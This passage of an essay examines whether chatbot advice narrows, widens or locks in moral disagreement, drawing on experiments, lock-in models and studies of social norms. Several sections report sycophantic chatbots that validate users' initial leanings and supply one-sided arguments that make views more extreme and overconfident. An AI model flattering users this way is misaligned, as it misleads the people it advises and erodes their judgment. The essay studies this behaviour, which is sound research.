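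The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The more sycophantic version had an added instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". To check how sycophantic the chatbots were, the researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the choices and had another language model record which ones came up. Even for the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

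The ordinary chatbot nevertheless moved people away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. This gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth, with the ordinary chatbot. Both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions.

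With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that chance could easily explain. The extra sycophancy cancelled most of the narrowing but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. The order of these results fits the two-community model, in which the gap shrinks less as *s* rises.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, most of whom expected a different result. Although 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to increase polarization. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would reduce polarization and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

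This probably happened because people had overlooked some of the arguments against their initial leaning, and the chatbot mentioned enough of them to affect their decisions. In one decision, three people each had $3 and could contribute to a shared fund that would grow by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant was leaning towards contributing little. The chatbot agreed that this was tempting, but pointed out that everyone would end up with less if they all did the same. The participant eventually contributed $1.61.

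Two other findings support this explanation. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The share of supporting arguments also predicted the size of the effect better than flattery or agreement did. A chatbot that compliments Ruth but raises a good point on Tom's behalf might do her less harm than one that doesn't compliment her but argues only her side.

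However, some of the narrowing may be an artefact of how the researchers measured choices. If someone can only answer yes or no, any confusion that makes them switch will look like a move towards the other side. When the researchers replaced the three yes-or-no choices, two of which were moral, with participants' confidence in each option, the average reduction was 0.13 standard deviations. The improvement in accuracy is good evidence against confusion as a general explanation, but moral decisions have no correct answers to check.

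The decisions also differ from Ruth's in what the chatbot was told. It usually received a fair summary of the problem, because the researchers supplied an opening message and only about one participant in seven edited it. That gave it enough information to come up with arguments on both sides, whereas Ruth's chatbot would have only her own account.

Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that user demand would make chatbots more polarizing. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, most participants chose the flattering chatbot, perhaps because they were discussing their own lives, and people probably want more support with a personal problem than with how to split $3. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

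### A smaller gap but more variety

The overall spread of views can grow even if chatbots narrow the gap between people who lean in opposite directions. Suppose two people rate an act at 7 and two others rate it at 3. The gap between the pairs is 4, and so is the variance. After talking to a chatbot, one person in each pair becomes more extreme and the other moves toward the opposite side. The first pair's ratings are now 9 and 4, and the second pair's are 1 and 6. The pairs average 6.5 and 3.5, so the gap has narrowed to 3, but the variance has risen to 8.5. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their measure of polarization and the overall spread of choices can move in opposite directions.

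In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the overall spread of opinions. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots. Three-quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, organizers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree.

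On average, the conversations with chatbots moved opinions in much the same direction as the deliberative polls had. But they did not bring people closer together:

| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions | Fell by 0.13 | Rose by about 0.1 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | Fell by 0.31 | No clear change (+0.03) |

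Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may be more sycophantic than people with opposing political views, which would weaken the pull towards agreement. The rise in spread was not significantly larger than in the group that discussed travel (*p* = 0.07), so the evidence that chatbots increased the spread is weak. The evidence that they did not reduce it the way the polls did is somewhat stronger, though the polls involved different people and much more than a ten-minute conversation.

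This comparison matters for community moral correction because participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to people who disagree with them. A chatbot can give the same arguments, but nobody in the conversation holds the opposing view. The comparison is also a reminder that people can hear good arguments and change their minds without becoming more alike.

### When chatbots make views more extreme

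In other experiments, sycophantic chatbots did make people's views more extreme. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied 3,285 people who discussed divisive political topics with chatbots. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first experiment covered gun control, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, others talked to one that questioned their views, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The first two experiments also included an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions.

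The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one did the opposite. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary chatbot had no effect on political attitudes.

These results contradict the narrowing in the 30 decisions less than they first appear to. In both studies, adding sycophancy made people more likely to stay with or strengthen their initial position. The studies differ mainly in the effect of the ordinary chatbot, which drew people closer together on unfamiliar decisions about money but left their views unchanged on gun control or abortion. People who have argued about abortion for years have probably heard most of what a chatbot could add, and their view may be part of who they are. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy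 may be more harmful on such subjects.

The studies also suggest that the selection of arguments influences people more than validation does in both kinds of task. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, some chatbots provided facts and others merely agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the more extreme attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

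The two-community model can't produce this result as it stands, because a chatbot that only echoes a user never goes beyond the user's view. But a chatbot that supplies new arguments for one side may return a stronger version of the user's view. Setting *s* to 1.2 would represent this. Each round would then move everyone 10% further from 5, so one round would widen the gap between village and city from 4 to 4.4.

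Some commentators are more hopeful about politics. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026) reports that all the widely used chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called its methods questionable at best. The analysis examined how chatbots shape political conversations, but it did not follow real users to see whether they changed their minds.

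The historian Stephen Mihm also expects chatbots to bring people together, much as a few television networks gave Americans a common picture of events in the 1950s and 1960s. But Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, warns that this could lead to a new kind of groupthink, because models favour conventional wisdom. He cites research in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in which people moderated their views after talking to chatbots. This is apparently Hruschka and Appel (2026), *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, whose two experiments used chatbots that opposed each participant's most polarized attitudes, which an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to do.

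### Sycophancy in a social network

If a chatbot returns a slightly stronger version of a user's view each time, that view could become much stronger over many conversations. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of this process. A user mentions a hunch and the chatbot affirms it. The user then returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. Even an ideally rational user, who updates correctly on all the evidence received, can end up confident in something false.

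That model has one user and one chatbot, so nobody else can object. In July 2026, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, added other people. Each person in their model has a number, *H*, that is positive if they lean towards a false belief and negative if they lean towards the truth. Three influences change it:

- Conversations with a sycophantic chatbot push people towards one of two stable positions, one false and one true.
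- Social conformity pulls people towards their neighbours' views.
- Random events move people in either direction.

In the simulations, a network without any better-informed members stayed stuck in the false belief, because people conformed to neighbours who also held it. Ghosh and colleagues then made a small number of the best-connected people "teachers", who ignore their neighbours and move steadily towards the truth. The majority hardly responded at first, but then the false belief stopped being stable and the average view switched to the true one.

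The researchers also compared a few fast-changing teachers with many slow-changing ones, keeping the product of the teachers' speed and their share of the network's connections constant. A few fast teachers worked better when the teachers' own starting belief was sufficiently mistaken.

The two-community model leaves out that a community can fail to correct a member whose chatbot has misled them, because the others may have heard the same thing from theirs. Somebody has to disagree, and it helps if many people listen to that person. In Ruth's parish this might be the priest, provided he forms his view independently of the same chatbot.

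Ghosh and colleagues tested their formulas against simulations, not real people. The formulas were least accurate for networks in which people's friends are mostly friends with one another, as they tend to be in a village or congregation. The model also requires a true position for the teachers to move towards. On a contested moral question, people would disagree about who the teachers were.

Another simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), tested how personalization affects group discussion, using language models to play both the people and the chatbot. In a mixed group, a chatbot with the user's profile changed the outcome most compared with having no chatbot, while a neutral one with no information about its user changed it least. Instructions to be more or less agreeable had little effect by comparison. If real groups behave similarly, what a chatbot remembers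 about Ruth could matter more than how agreeable it is to her, but simulated people may respond to advice differently from real ones.

### Moving in the same direction without converging

People can also all change in the same way and remain as different as before. If every villager and city-dweller moved up by one point, the group averages would rise from 3 and 7 to 4 and 8, and the gap would still be 4. An experiment on values found something like this.

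In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. Before writing about the second, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help participants think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. A control group instead read a fixed list of considerations generated by the same three models. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about which values mattered most to them.

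Participants who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to values that concern a person's own interests, such as achievement, and less to values that concern other people, such as tradition and caring for others. The shift was moderate (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51 across the three chatbots) and in much the same direction for each. But Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or written advice had become more alike. By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI, the shift in values had almost disappeared.

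With only 200 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed a small amount of convergence. It still shows why researchers shouldn't infer convergence from a shared change in the average. But such a change could matter even if communities continued to differ. If chatbots led everyone to think a little more about their own interests, people like Ruth in every community might become slower to call their brothers.

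### From one choice to a lasting moral view

A change in a single choice is weaker evidence than a change in someone's moral views. A participant who sends a stranger an extra dollar after talking to a chatbot may have noticed something about the rules of the game without becoming more generous. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded each choice right after the conversation, and the next decision was about something else. The chatbot reduced polarization about as much in the last five decisions as in the first five, so the effect did not wear off during the hour. But nobody checked whether participants would choose differently a week later.

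Some effects of chatbots on opinions do last. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people talked to GPT-4o for six minutes about American support for Ukraine. A version instructed to make their views more moderate reduced polarization, and a weaker effect remained a month later. Lyu and Teng also found lasting changes in moral judgment, but in both cases the chatbot had a goal that ordinary ones don't have.

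In the two-community model, each round starts where the last one ended, so it matters a great deal how long effects last. If people return to their old views between conversations, the gap between village and city will never shrink by more than it does in the first round. But if even part of each change persists, many small changes could add up.

Whether AI makes people drift apart or converge also depends on what they would have done without it, and few of these experiments included advice from another person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. The AI advisers shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but the average donation did not differ between the three groups.

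The AI and human advisers also made similar recommendations. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for AI and £35.90 for humans. The AI suggestions were no more uniform, with a standard deviation of £18.40 compared with £16.30 for humans. This is some evidence against the idea that replacing human advice with AI must make advice more uniform. But the human advisers came from a pool of research participants, not from each person's own community, so the researchers could not have detected the loss of a community's particular outlook.

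## Could convergence become permanent, and what would be lost?

If a chatbot's default values made moral views in the village and the city more alike, people could still change their minds later. Convergence does lasting harm if people agree on a mistake and then have no way of discovering it. This is the worry behind value lock-in, the extreme form of convergence. Most writing on lock-in concerns what governments or companies might do with very advanced AI. A smaller literature is about whether ordinary advice could have the same result without anyone intending it.

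### The argument for lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a central concern of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares society to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. His example is ancient China, where rival philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, ideas could still change, but much less easily. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similarly open period, and that AI could end it.

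MacAskill's essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives the fuller argument. It uses a definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

In the past, values changed partly because rulers died, children did not copy their parents, and rivals or inventions disrupted plans. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still followed the constitution. Leaders might live indefinitely, and a single world power would have no rivals. A government would not need to achieve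 all this at once. It could use ten secure years in power to secure another twenty, and then another forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

He thinks moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents. He also suggests that it may depend on new generations forming their views without too much pressure from older ones. If children everywhere took their moral questions to AI systems that had learned from their parents' opinions, new generations could become a weaker source of moral change, even without a dictator.

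Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill never measures how open the present age is, and that MacAskill describes a single global culture elsewhere in his book. Schliesser adds that technology need not make values uniform. Writing let ideas last for thousands of years, but it also greatly increased their number. He thinks the absence of an empire helped rival outlooks survive in the Hundred Schools period, which was also the Warring States period. If he is right, the effect of AI will depend heavily on how many independent states, companies and churches remain.

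Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) makes a different objection, that things can last without their values staying the same. Cities and nations outlive their members but still change a great deal, and so does long-lived software. This seems right about chatbots, since companies replace their models often and a default value could last for centuries only if it survived hundreds of replacements. It might do so, for example, if each new model learned the value from people who had learned it from the previous one.

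### How advice could lock in a belief

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a loop in which people take a model's advice, then say or do things that developers record as human behaviour and use to train later models. Researchers already know that models get worse when they train repeatedly on text that other models wrote, but in this loop the influence reaches the training data through people. Suppose Ruth decides, after consulting a chatbot, that adult siblings owe each other very little, and writes this on a forum. A developer who removed every AI-written sentence from the training data would still keep Ruth's post.

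Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned the loop into a mathematical model. In it, everyone is trying to estimate an unknown number, *μ*:

1. In each round, every person gets a new measurement of *μ*, with a random error that is independent of everyone else's.
2. Each person combines their own measurements into a private estimate. Its precision, which is how certain the person is entitled to be, grows by the same amount every round.
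3. The AI collects everyone's overall beliefs and combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones.
4. Each person adds the AI's belief to their private estimate, as though the AI had reached it independently. The result is their new overall belief, which the AI collects in the next round.

The mistake is in step 4. Part of what the AI tells Ruth is the opinion she gave it earlier, so she counts that opinion twice. She becomes more certain than her evidence warrants, and then reports that certainty back to the AI.

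The size of the problem depends on trust. Qiu and colleagues represent it with a trust matrix, *W*, whose entries measure how much one party trusts another. An entry of 0 means ignoring the other party's belief, 0.5 means halving the certainty it claims, and 1 means taking that certainty at face value. Unlike the weights in DeGroot's model, the entries in a row need not sum to 1. If *p* lists the precision of everyone's private estimates and *q* the precision of their overall beliefs, then *q*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + *Wq*(*t*).

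The outcome depends on the spectral radius of *W*, which is roughly the factor by which recycled certainty grows each round. If it is above 1, recycled certainty grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady pace, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. Suppose the *N* parties are one AI and *N* − 1 users who talk only to the AI. The AI trusts each user by *λ*₁, and each user trusts the AI by *λ*₂. The spectral radius is then the square root of (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂, so lock-in occurs when (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is greater than 1.

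Suppose 1,000 users each trust the AI at 0.9, the AI trusts each of them at 0.002, and each user starts with a certainty of 1. The AI's combined certainty is then 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. Each user accepts 90% of that, so the users' opinions come back to them with a certainty of 1.8.

| AI's trust in each user | (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ | Weight of the first opinions after ten loops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
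| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.35 | Beliefs approach the true value |
| 0.002 | 1.8 | 357 | Lock-in |

### How much the theorem proves

Locking in a "false" belief may do little harm if the belief is nearly right. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold people have no chance of settling on exactly the right number, but a very close answer also counts as false. When 1,000 people make independent errors, their average typically misses by only about 3% of one person's typical error, so a population that locked in its first average might do quite well. The danger is much greater when people begin with the same prejudice, as most members of a slaveholding society did. The model leaves out shared errors of this kind, which later experience would most need to correct.

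A large number of users does not guarantee lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to exceed 0.1. But if an AI simply averages its users, its trust in all of them adds up to 1. Lock-in then requires *λ*₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users trust the AI's belief more than their own.

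Fresh evidence doesn't break the loop in the model, even though users keep taking measurements and, in the general equations, the AI does too. This is because the evidence arrives at a steady rate while the recycled certainty multiplies. A better safeguard would be for users and developers to work out which part of a belief came from them and discount it. Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking and abilities that a model acquires without human data. Those should help more with arithmetic or medicine than with moral questions such as what Ruth owes Tom.

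The model also assumes there is a true answer. Someone who doubts that moral questions have one can't call the outcome a false belief. They might still object that an early majority view had become permanent, and that people felt far more certain of it than their reasons justified.

The theorem does not support advising people to talk to one another instead. Every entry in the trust matrix is zero or positive, so adding trust between users can never lower the spectral radius and often raises it. In the safe case above, suppose each user also trusts ten friends at 0.05 each. The friends add 0.5 to the 0.9 from the AI, the total passes 1, and beliefs lock in. Beliefs also lock in without any AI if everyone in a community trusts ten friends at 0.2 each.

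Real communities probably have this weakness too. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, points out that in the standard models of how groups pool their views, people count the same opinion more than once, and cites an experiment in which participants failed to discount repeated information properly. If Ruth's friend hears Ruth's version from three neighbours, the friend may treat them as three independent witnesses.

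Separate villages would settle on different errors, and a traveller could notice that they disagreed. An AI with users in every village could give them all the same error, and then nobody would have another view to compare it with. The better argument for communities in this model is that there are many of them, even though each may reason no better than an AI and its users.

### Holding people to their own past

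A personal assistant could also make values harder to change without making people alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people who each have an AI that keeps a record of their values and pulls them towards it. Suppose Ruth's assistant moves its record a tenth of the way towards her current view each week. If her view on whether it is acceptable to cut off a sibling softens from 8 to 5 and stays there, the record will still be at about 6 ten weeks later. Until the record catches up, the assistant's advice will pull her back towards her old view.

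In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either is keeping up with a changing world. They call this a trust trap, and they recommend assistants that adapt, since a slow or rigid one can hold a person to outdated values. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the problem comes from a shared AI that gives too much weight to what its users believe. A company could therefore fix one problem and still have the other. Neither model used data on whether people's moral views had become harder to change.

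### A simulation and a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority saw the group's opinions and gave its own, and each simulated person then updated theirs. Opinions on all four topics eventually clustered near one extreme. On one topic, the average rose from near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 to around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

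This is weak evidence about people. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, limited their opinions to fewer than ten words, and forbade them to answer that the issue was complex. Those rules could easily push a group towards an extreme. The theorem does not predict that shift, because pooling balanced opinions should produce a view near the middle. The model's own leanings may have determined which side prevailed.

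The researchers' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is 1 when the concepts in a set of messages are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. They applied it mainly to the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

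Overall, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, diversity fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the increases may come from users discovering more things to do with a chatbot.

The trend also turned downwards at all three of the website's switches to a new model version that had enough data. The researchers regard this as the best sign of a feedback loop, since most other influences would change gradually. Among the heaviest 1% of users, after adjusting for language, date and other differences, all six diversity measures pointed to a loss after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

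Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version differs from the old one in abilities and style as well as in what it has learned from people, and any of these could change what users ask about. The measure also records only which subjects people raised, and two users who both mention marriage and forgiveness may hold opposite views on each.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) shows why this distinction matters. In programming contests on the website Kaggle, entries became more alike in their code, but Burtch found no sign that contestants' approaches to the problems had. The WildChat data therefore give some reason to look for a feedback loop, but very little reason to think anyone's values have become locked in.

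### Why disagreement can be useful

If people did converge on one outlook, they would lose the chance to see how other outlooks worked in practice. John Stuart Mill argued this in *On Liberty* (1859), calling for "different experiments of living". Customs reflect what earlier people learned, but those people may have had too little experience, misread it, or lived in circumstances unlike ours. Somebody has to live differently before anyone can find out whether a custom is mistaken or no longer fits. If every family in the country dealt with an absent brother as the chatbot advised, nobody would know how Ruth's life would have gone in a place with other expectations.

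The philosopher Kevin Zollman formalized a related idea in models published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the earlier version with a group of doctors. An old drug works half the time, and a new one works either slightly more or slightly less often than that. In each round, every doctor gives a batch of patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If the new drug is better but a run of bad luck persuades every doctor to drop it, they will never learn that it is better.

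Zollman compared groups in which every doctor saw everyone's results with rings in which each doctor saw only two colleagues' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were right less often. In a ring, one doctor's misleading results reached few others, and the rest went on using the new drug long enough to show that it worked. In the 2010 version, which allowed a wider range of beliefs, strong initial opinions had a similar benefit. But when doctors had both strong opinions and few contacts, they often failed to agree at all, so disagreement had to last for a while and then end for the group to benefit.

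Research on stomach ulcers followed a similar course. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Researchers did not seriously return to the theory until the late 1970s, and in 2005 two of them won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

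However, Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited contact helps only in a narrow range of cases. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%. When Rosenstock's team made that difference somewhat larger, or gave the doctors more colleagues or bigger batches of patients, the ring lost its advantage and was just slower. Zollman now says that diversity helps mainly with hard problems, and that some ways of preserving it can polarize a group.

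Many moral questions seem hard in this sense. The effects of a norm about caring for parents take decades to appear and vary from one family to the next. But people who disagree about family duty may also disagree about what a good result is, whereas the doctors agree on what counts as a cure. The model is more useful for the parts of a moral dispute that depend on consequences, such as whether families who cut off a relative later regret it.

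A shared chatbot that learned from everyone and advised everyone would resemble the fully connected group, in which one misleading run of experience reaches everybody. Using several independent systems might reduce that risk. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel, 2025) describes an experiment that divided the same training data among different numbers of models, then retrained them on their own output ten times. Performance held up better in the more diverse sets and declined faster with a single model. The experiment measured the models' performance, not the quality of their moral advice.

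### When agreement is progress

The agreement that slavery is wrong is about as clear a case as there is of moral convergence that made the world better, and few people would want to keep a slaveholding society for comparison. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1700. In 1948 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted with no votes against and eight abstentions, prohibited it in all its forms. Mauritania, usually counted as the last country to abolish slavery by law, did so in 1981. Forced labour continues, so the agreement is stronger in principle than in practice.

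Mill would not have objected to this. He expected people to dispute fewer questions as they improved, and thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths they no longer contested. He worried that people would forget the reasons for a belief that nobody challenged, so he wanted teachers to keep presenting the case against it. That would preserve the benefit of an argument without anyone having to sincerely defend slavery.

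Yet the agreement began with people most of their neighbours thought were wrong. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) quotes MacAskill's praise for Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who denounced slavery when many Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves. MacAskill argues that moral progress needs "heretics" who can put up with ridicule. A chatbot trained on respectable opinion in Lay's time would probably have advised him to calm down. A sycophantic one might have encouraged him, but also many other people whose unusual views were mistaken.

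So whether a convergence counts as progress depends on how people reached it as well as how many now agree. One good sign is that people reached the same view independently. Quakers in Pennsylvania and the enslaved people who revolted in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791 came to reject slavery from very different positions. Not all of the agreement was independent, since Britain also used its navy and empire to spread abolition. But a million people who took a view from the same model would provide much less support for it than a million who reached it independently, for the same reason that Ruth's friend should not count three neighbours as three witnesses.

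It also matters whether the people who are harmed have been heard. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in London in 1789, and British readers learned from it what slaveholders had left out. If opinion shifts as more people hear from those affected, they are probably correcting a mistake. Tom never spoke in Ruth's conversation. Agreement that grew out of millions of conversations like hers would deserve less confidence, even if it turned out to be right.

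Another question is whether people could still leave the agreement if they found something wrong with it. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as writing that if lock-in is unavoidable, we should push for open-minded values, but that it would be better to remove the risk altogether. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent the errors we can't yet see. He acknowledges the paradox that preventing lock-in might require locking in some institutions, such as those that protect free speech. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to do this worldwide could also impose its own values.

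Researchers could test part of this by asking users for their views and reasons before and after a company changes an AI model's default on a question such as what adult siblings owe each other. If users' views followed the new default, and moved back when the company restored the old one, their agreement would depend on the product. If they kept their views and could explain them to someone who disagreed, their agreement would look more like something they had learned.

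## Would weaker community correction be a bad thing?

A friend or priest who wanted Ruth to call her brother could show disapproval, talk to others about her or greet her less warmly. Neighbours can put the same pressure on someone who has done nothing wrong. If private AI advice weakens that pressure, people gain or lose depending on what their community was correcting them for.

### Mill on prevailing opinion

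In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the tyranny of prevailing opinion can be more oppressive than many kinds of political oppression because it reaches further into daily life and "leaves fewer means of escape". He also thought that social intolerance makes people hide unpopular opinions rather than give them up.

People who depend heavily on their community are the most exposed to its pressure. A woman whose husband beats her may hear from her mother, her friends and her priest that she should forgive him and go home. A convert may lose his family and his job. Many Amish communities shun baptized members who leave the church, and relatives may refuse to eat at the same table with them. Community correction follows its usual steps in these cases. Exclusion made players more generous in Feinberg and colleagues' games, but it could have enforced an unfair rule just as well.

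Such a person can ask a chatbot for an opinion without the community punishing them for it, as long as nobody finds the conversation. The chatbot may also be their only source of advice that isn't based on the norm that traps them. Kadous and colleagues listed chatbots' readiness to recommend distance from other people as a failing, but a wife whose husband beats her may need that distance.

Mill still wanted people to correct one another. He thought they could reason with someone, plead with him, avoid his company and warn others about him. He even wished people felt freer to point out each other's faults than good manners allowed. He objected to punishing people for conduct that harmed nobody else. Ruth's silence affects Tom, so Mill would have objected less to a friend pressing her about it.

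If private AI counsel weakens the kind of social pressure that Mill opposed, it will weaken other kinds too. The husband can also take his side of the story to a chatbot and avoid the neighbour who would have been appalled by it.

### A norm that most men privately rejected

Communities sometimes enforce a norm that most members don't believe in. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In October 2017 the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the 29 others in his group.

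Each man answered anonymously on his phone whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. 87% agreed, but about three-quarters of the men guessed too low. Researchers call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but act against it because they wrongly believe that most others reject it.

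The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their group. Afterward, all the men chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service, and the researchers phoned them three to five months later. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. The company told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

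| Outcome | Without the information | Increase with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 9 percentage points |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home months later | 6% | 10 points |
| Wife had interviewed for a job outside the home | 1% | 5 points |
| Woman chose the survey job outside the home | 18% | 15 points |
| Woman turned up to do that job | 15% | 11 points |

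The extra sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. Their sign-up rate rose from 21% to about a third, while the rate among the other men did not change. This is good evidence that misjudging their neighbours had held some men back. The information's effect on women's working lives is less clear, because husbands reported the later outcomes and the study was too small to detect a change in employment.

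The men might have claimed to support women working because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some people in the national survey a list of contentious policies and asked only how many they supported. Others were asked the same question about the same list with women working added, so nobody had to reveal his view of it. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that 80% supported it, close to the 82% who said so directly.

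*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicates the underestimation among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but reports very different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. People may therefore misjudge their neighbours' views on one part of a norm but not on another.

### Would a chatbot have helped these men?

In a group of 30, 87% is about 26 men. Suppose each of the 26 asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to let his wife work, and each hears that it would not. They already held that view but didn't know how many others shared it, and most would still think that few did. Private advice could therefore reassure all of them and leave the norm in place.

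It could also make the problem worse. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. These men misjudged other men's views a great deal, while men who often discussed the subject misjudged them very little. This is only a correlation, and men may find the subject easier to raise when they know their friends agree. But if men learn what their friends think by talking with them, moving those conversations to a chatbot would keep their agreement hidden.

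A chatbot could help by telling the man about the national poll, as the survey company told the women. It could also help him prepare to raise the subject with a friend. The benefit to his community would come from his conversation with the friend. If he felt reassured and never raised the subject, he might help his own wife while the man next door went on believing that everyone disapproved.

### Learning from the people one has wronged

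Most of the men in Riyadh needed only to find out that others agreed with them, but many American slaveholders sincerely believed they were doing right and needed someone to show them they were wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people with power over others tend to mistake their own interests for what is right, and that debate among themselves seldom corrects this. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) describes social movements as a way to counteract the moral biases of the powerful.

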